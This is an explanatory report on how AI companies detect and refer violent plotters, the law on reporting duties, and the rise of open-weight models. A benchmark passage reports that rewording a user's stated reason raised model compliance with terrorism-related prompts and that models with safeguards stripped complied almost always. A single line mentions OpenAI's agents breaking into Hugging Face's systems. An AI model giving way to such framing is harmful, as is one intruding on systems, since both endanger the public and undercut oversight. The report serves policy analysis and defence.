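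OpenAI links to two news stories as evidence that the referrals help. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been detained in June, so this referral can't be one of the 200. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies, which might show whether he was making up a story or whether the chatbot introduced the idea of violence.

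OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and a new one every six months after that. The company will decide what data to include. The most informative figures would be the share of referrals that police considered serious and the number of attackers whose accounts reviewers had seen before the attack.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Plotters are hard to find in AI companies' records because they are such a small share of users. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is planning violence. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged users would be a plotter.

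Human reviewers improve this a great deal because they can often see that a violent passage belongs to a novel or a history essay. Outside evidence, such as a recent gun purchase or an earlier call to the police, improves it further. The table continues the example, and its success rates are also invented.

| Stage | Plotters left | Innocent users left | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
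| All users | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 1 in a million |
| After the detector | 990 | About 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review, which keeps 90% of plotters and 1% of the others | 891 | About 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| After a check of outside evidence, which keeps 80% of plotters and 1% of the others | 713 | About 100 | 7 in 8 |

A company could afford to review a million flagged users once. At ten minutes per person, the work would occupy about 90 full-time employees for a year. If the detector flagged a million new people every week, the company would need nearly 5,000 employees.

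The stages would work less well together than the table suggests, because the software detector and the human reviewer can make the same mistakes. Both may flag a crime novelist whose research looks alarming, or miss a plotter who claims to be writing a novel.

The last stage also needs information that AI companies don't have. At Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, while OpenAI knew about the conversations. To combine this information in this example, the company would have to give the police the names of about 11,000 users, more than nine in ten of them innocent, or the police would have to share their files with the company. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter suggest that it selects cases much more strictly than in the third row. This protects innocent users, but the police may never hear about some plotters whom they would have identified by checking their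 files.

### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act permits but doesn't require a provider to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise, investigators generally need a warrant for the content of messages. The Act dates from 1986, and courts have yet to settle how far it applies to chatbots. Federal law does require companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to look for it. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, so if the government forced a company to search its users' conversations, a court might treat the company as a government agent and throw out the evidence.

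Canadian privacy law also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. OpenAI was therefore free to report Van Rootselaar but had no legal duty to.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would change less than the public debate suggests. It would not require companies to notify the police or, as Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains, to search for harmful content. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. These reports would fill some of the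 gaps in OpenAI's figure.

The government could still introduce a duty to report, because the bill lets it add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to kill. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of important questions to such regulations. On 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The attorney general of British Columbia has separately asked for changes to the Criminal Code that would hold AI companies accountable.

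Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it comes to suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even one that is only likely to happen. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users. This definition fits social networks well, but it is less clear whether it fits chatbots, which also write part of the conversations they store. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a company that never reviews its users' conversations will have no suspicions to report.

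### Arguments over a duty to report

One argument for a duty to report is that a company may lose customers if it reports its users, while other people suffer if it stays silent. Kraakman's argument for making gatekeepers liable applies to this situation. Each AI company also sets its own policy on informing the police, as the law professor Emily Laidlaw notes in the Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). A law could give them a common threshold, and auditors could check the decisions afterwards, as Varga proposes. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions.

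Diab thinks these comparisons fail. Professionals who assess threats rely on a person's history, circumstances and access to weapons, and still find the task difficult. An AI company usually has only what the user typed. If it can be punished for not reporting, it will report whatever looks doubtful, and the police will have to sort through the reports. Few of the suspicious-activity reports that banks file are known to lead to action, which supports this concern. Laidlaw calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" and wants any law to be narrow.

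Civil liberties groups worry about C-34 even without a duty to report. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear obligations, combined with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will make companies overcautious. The Logic notes that people tell chatbots more intimate things than they post on social media, which makes every unnecessary review a greater invasion of privacy. A false accusation can also do severe harm. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son.

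Some people might also stop talking about violent thoughts, including people whom a calm conversation would have helped. Nobody has measured this for chatbots, but there is some evidence from therapy. In 1976 California's highest court ruled in the Tarasoff case that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten, and many states adopted a similar duty. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided violent patients. The study is a reason to take the objection seriously, although other differences between the states could account for part of the result, and chatbots are not therapists.

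Careful plotters may move to a service that doesn't report, or to a model they can download. If half the plotters in the example above left and everybody else stayed, only one flagged user in 2,000 would be a plotter. But attackers are often careless. Livelsberger, Bartkus and Van Rootselaar all used ordinary commercial chatbots. Van Rootselaar did so even after losing one account.

The details of a legal duty to report would matter more than whether one exists. If OpenAI was right that the June 2025 conversations showed no credible and imminent planning, a law that required companies to report only such planning would not have required a report. A law with a much lower threshold would have required one, but it would also have required reports on a very large number of harmless people.

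One compromise is for companies to report to an independent body of threat-assessment specialists, who would decide what to pass on. Canadian banks already send their reports to such an intermediary, and AI companies do the same with reports of child sexual abuse. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains that the center reviews such reports and sends them to the police. However, those reports often concern material that is itself illegal, and software can match known images, whereas most violent talk is legal and no software can reliably predict which of it will lead to a crime.

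Diab objects that the intermediary would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and would see only fragments of them. Whether the fragments would be enough depends on the intermediary's powers. If it could look up firearms records and earlier police calls, it could do the last check in the table without giving the police thousands of innocent people's names. It would also hold a lot of sensitive information, so it would need strict limits on what it keeps.

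Diab prefers voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies, like the one with OpenAI. These are quicker to arrange and easier to revise than a law. But OpenAI had a voluntary policy in June 2025, and the public learned of its decision only after eight people had died. C-34's disclosure rules would at least let a regulator see how companies make such decisions, and they would not force companies to report more people.

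### The encryption debate as a precedent

Police have worried before that a new technology would hide criminals from them. From 2014 the FBI warned that encryption was making suspects' messages unreadable, a problem it called "going dark". In February 2016 a group of academics, security specialists and former officials convened by Harvard University's Berkman Center replied in a report called *Don't Panic*. They accepted that encryption would hide some messages but expected other traces to grow. Many companies would avoid full encryption because they make money from their users' data, and records of who contacted whom, when and from where would mostly stay readable. Televisions, cars and other everyday objects would create new records through their microphones, cameras and internet connections.

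A chatbot company's servers ordinarily have to process a question in readable form to answer it, so the company's records can contain a plotter's intentions in his own words. Phone records rarely contain anything so revealing. A plotter who consults a chatbot may ask fewer people, which leaves fewer potential witnesses, but after an attack investigators probably gain more from the chatbot record than they lose from having fewer witnesses.

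The argument is weaker for prevention, because a new record helps only if somebody reads it, understands it and acts in time. In the invented plot used earlier to illustrate detection, the chance of detection fell from 80% to 51% when AI replaced the people the plotters would have asked. To bring it back to 80%, AI companies would have to expose about 59% of the plotters whom everyone else misses. That group includes plotters who never type anything alarming. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether the company comes anywhere near that rate.

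The new traces also may not last. *Don't Panic* predicted that companies' commercial interests would limit the spread of encryption, but two months later WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of more than a billion users. AI companies could decide to keep fewer records, to attract customers who value privacy or to avoid responsibility for what the records contain.

### Identity checks for stronger models

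A record is more useful if the company knows whose it is. Van Rootselaar's second account shows that a ban achieves little when a user can open another account under a different name or email address. Companies could check every user's identity, but this would burden hundreds of millions of people and create a large store of identity documents for thieves to target. Canada is already having a similar debate over age limits on social media. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to approve most adults based on their search and posting history, while people close to 16 will have to show photo identification or have their face scanned.

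AI companies have instead introduced checks for the models or functions that could do the most damage. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified users do more security work that could also help an attacker. It has a separate scheme for vetted life science researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain or defend important software.

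These checks let a company be strict with strangers without refusing every legitimate biologist or security tester. They can also make monitoring more accurate. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a biology model and ten are plotters. The detector from the earlier example would flag nearly all ten and about 100 innocent people, so about one flagged applicant in eleven would be a plotter, compared with one in a thousand when the detector screens all users. The gain would be smaller in reality, because a virologist's ordinary questions look more dangerous than most people's. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent applicants, about one flagged applicant in 100 would be a plotter.

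Identity checks meet one test of a good chokepoint, because only a few companies have the strongest models. They are weaker where an applicant can deceive the company or use somebody else's access. Fraudsters already open bank accounts with AI-generated documents, and the NCSC found attackers using illegally resold access to commercial models. A real laboratory's account may also have dozens of users. A company can reduce these risks by independently confirming where the applicant works and watching for sudden changes in how the account is used, much as banks do.

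Checking the credentials of AI users, like checking those of DNA customers, can't show what an approved person intends to do. Bruce Ivins would have passed such a check easily, so companies would still need to monitor how verified users behave.

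## AI models that leave no record with a company

Identity checks, reviewers and referrals work only if people use the AI company's own service. An open-weight model is a file, and anyone who has downloaded it can run it without an account. The developer never receives the questions, so it can't flag a conversation, ban the user or call the police. No provider can withdraw access either, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) by Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet.

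The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has. People who want to use them can rent machines from a cloud company or pay a hosting service to run the model, and the two arrangements leave different records.

| Where the model runs | Who knows the customer | Who could read the questions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| A hosting service for open models | The hosting service | The hosting service, if it keeps or checks them |
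| A rented machine | The cloud company | Normally only the user |
| The user's own computer | Nobody | Only the user, unless somebody gets hold of the computer |

The same model can appear in several rows. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights but also runs a chatbot that it can monitor.

### How many months open models trail closed ones

The strongest models are still closed, so a plotter who avoids AI companies has to use a weaker model. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, then compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched closed models from February. On simulated company networks, it got only about as far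 as a model from November 2025, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model in hacking ability, but that its overall ability was similar to that of a model from December 2025.

The best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. It compared them on an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October.

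| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had grown slightly. The October figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the hacking gap has widened again.

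Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers tune the models to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI adds that companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models, which makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. That matters less here because a plotter can't use an unreleased model.

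An average lag is a poor guide to when open models will make a particular advance, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether they will repeat the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was significantly less capable than the best closed models. It reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American systems, according to Hadley.

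A plotter who wants to run a model at home has to wait longer for a capable one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier. If that still holds, a home computer can now run a model that does about as well on general tests as OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. o3 beat most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, although a small model with the same general score might do worse on such a specialised subject.

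### What the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark measured

A plotter needs only a model good enough for the plot, and that model may be much weaker than the best one. On 1 July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of the group's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Testers gave 27 models (23 open and four closed) almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave "usable uplift".

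To judge uplift, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much further the model's answer went. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help anyone. "Usable" therefore means better than a search engine. The benchmark did not test whether anybody could carry out the advice.

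Models fully refused 57% of the prompts. In another 15% of responses, they refused at first but then supplied the content. Changing only the user's stated reason for asking raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in a group that included operational security, or how to avoid getting caught. Such advice belongs to GovAI's second channel, in which AI makes plots less visible, and developers seem to have guarded against it less than against help with explosives.

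Two of the open models were versions whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing safeguards can make a model less capable, so a model that always complies may still give poor answers.

Among the other models, openness did not determine the safety ranking. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest, though four closed models are too few for a firm comparison. Anthropic may have a record of a request that Claude refuses, but nobody except the user finds out when Falcon3 refuses one on a laptop.

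### Safeguards on biological AI models

Scientists also use specialised models, for example to design proteins. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counted 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards, and over half of the models that did were general-purpose language models. Of the leading language models in the count, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. An earlier count, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, had found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models.

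The figure is low partly because the count includes many tools for ordinary drug design, which may not need safeguards. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard their software found, but the software checked most models without human review and could have missed some safeguards. The staff also did not assess whether the safeguards work.

Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through a programming interface, where the developer could see how people use them. Most developers therefore have little chance of noticing misuse, which leaves detection to the DNA suppliers.

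### What offenders are known to have used

The attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge all used commercial chatbots, as did most other attackers whose use of AI has become public. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI helped with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools.

This pattern may partly reflect what investigators can find. A company can search its records once the police give it a name, while a local model leaves evidence only on a device that the user may have wiped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 28 of 30 known cases involve a company's chatbot and two involve a local model. If investigators discover 90% of chatbot cases but only 30% of local ones, the true numbers are about 31 and seven, and the local share is 18% instead of 7%. Investigators could therefore be missing a good deal of local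 use, but in this example it would be the majority only if they were more than 14 times as likely to discover chatbot use.

The interviews with former Boko Haram members avoid this problem because they don't depend on company records or seized devices. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that members named ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Both factions had trained specialists, so they were better placed than most lone plotters to run their own models. They paid for subscriptions instead, probably because commercial chatbots were easier to use and good enough.

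Other crimes suggest that violent plotters could move to open models. Tangermann (2026), in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, attributes a major surge in child sexual abuse material online to partly or fully open models. Mainstream companies block and report such material, which gives offenders a strong reason to use other models, and the images themselves show investigators that offenders are doing so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also found attackers using cheap open models. Violent plotters have had less reason to switch, since chatbots often answered them and companies rarely told the police. If referrals to the police become common and well known, more plotters may switch.

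Hadley expects terrorists to run AI models without safeguards on private hardware. The Coventry researchers, who are more sceptical, argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley replies that these models fit that description and are also hard to detect. This is more convincing for small models than for the largest, which need expensive machines and people who can run them. Broekaert and Clarke, who take a sober view of Islamic State's use of AI, also list open models among the problems counter-terrorism agencies should not overlook.

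### Traces that remain

Downloading a model can leave a record with the website that hosts it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Its rules forbid models designed for break-ins or malicious code. In October it took down one that its maker had openly advertised for cyberattacks, but similar ones stayed up, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently.

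Taking a model down doesn't remove the copies people already have, but it may still help, because a plotter without technical skill depends on someone else having removed the safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguishes between a determined criminal removing the safeguards and a platform offering the modified model to everyone. A list of people who downloaded such models would be much less useful to the police, because it would consist largely of hobbyists, researchers and people who dislike refusals, and would miss anyone who got a copy from a friend.

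A cloud company knows who pays for a machine but normally doesn't see the questions users put to a model running on it. A hosting service receives every question, so it could monitor users much as OpenAI does. Hadley wants these services to make proportionate checks on customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. Such checks might expose a criminal business that resells access, but a lone plotter asking a few dozen questions would use too little computing power to stand out. Even a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $1.19 with one of DeepSeek's models.

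The user's own computer may hold the model and saved conversations. Police usually search it after an arrest or an attack, when the evidence can help convict someone but is too late to serve as a warning. If police routinely recorded which model a suspect had used and where it ran, researchers could at least tell whether plotters were moving away from commercial chatbots.

Because so few traces remain after release, several proposals focus on the period before it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers estimate how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. Hadley wants developers to try removing the safeguards themselves and publish the result, and he knows of no major open release for which this was done. He thinks a controlled release, or none, may be right for a highly capable model whose safeguards are easy to remove. The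 White House's voluntary review of leading models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### The case for open weights and the case for limits

A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. The developer can't later change or withdraw the model, so users don't depend on a few firms, most of them American or Chinese. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. The privacy of these models hides people planning an attack or fraud, but it also protects a novelist or troubled teenager whose conversations a company might otherwise misread and report.

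Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

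The main argument for limiting the release of open models is that release is permanent, whereas a company can restrict a closed model the same day it turns out to be dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this permanence puts great pressure on developers to make the right decision before release, although tests are better at finding signs of danger than at showing that a model is safe. But limits in one country would have little effect if developers elsewhere kept publishing, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

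Few people in this debate want to ban open models altogether. Hadley calls them among the most valuable developments in AI, and Tech Against Terrorism prefers controls on testing and distribution. The disagreement is mostly about the few most capable models, where a mistake would do the most harm and defenders would also gain the most from access.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

AISI describes the four to seven months by which open models lag closed ones in hacking as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor who uses it, check identities and refer suspects. Defenders can use the same months to fix what the models could attack. That is enough time for many software patches, but the American rules on DNA orders don't take full effect until October 2027, ten months from now. If open models lag by a similar amount in biology,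 which can't be inferred from AISI's hacking tests, they could match today's closed models before then. GLM-5.2 already blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

Open models also limit how much company records can make up for lost traces. In the invented plot used earlier, AI companies would have to expose 59% of the plotters whom everyone else misses to bring detection back to 80%. If a quarter of those plotters ran open models themselves, the companies would have to expose 79% of the rest. If more than 41% did, detection would stay below 80% even if the companies exposed all the rest.

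Controls on materials, payments and networks apply whichever model an offender uses. A model may advise offenders on how to attract less attention at these points, and the benchmark suggests that many open models would, but offenders still have to buy the materials, make the payments and log in.
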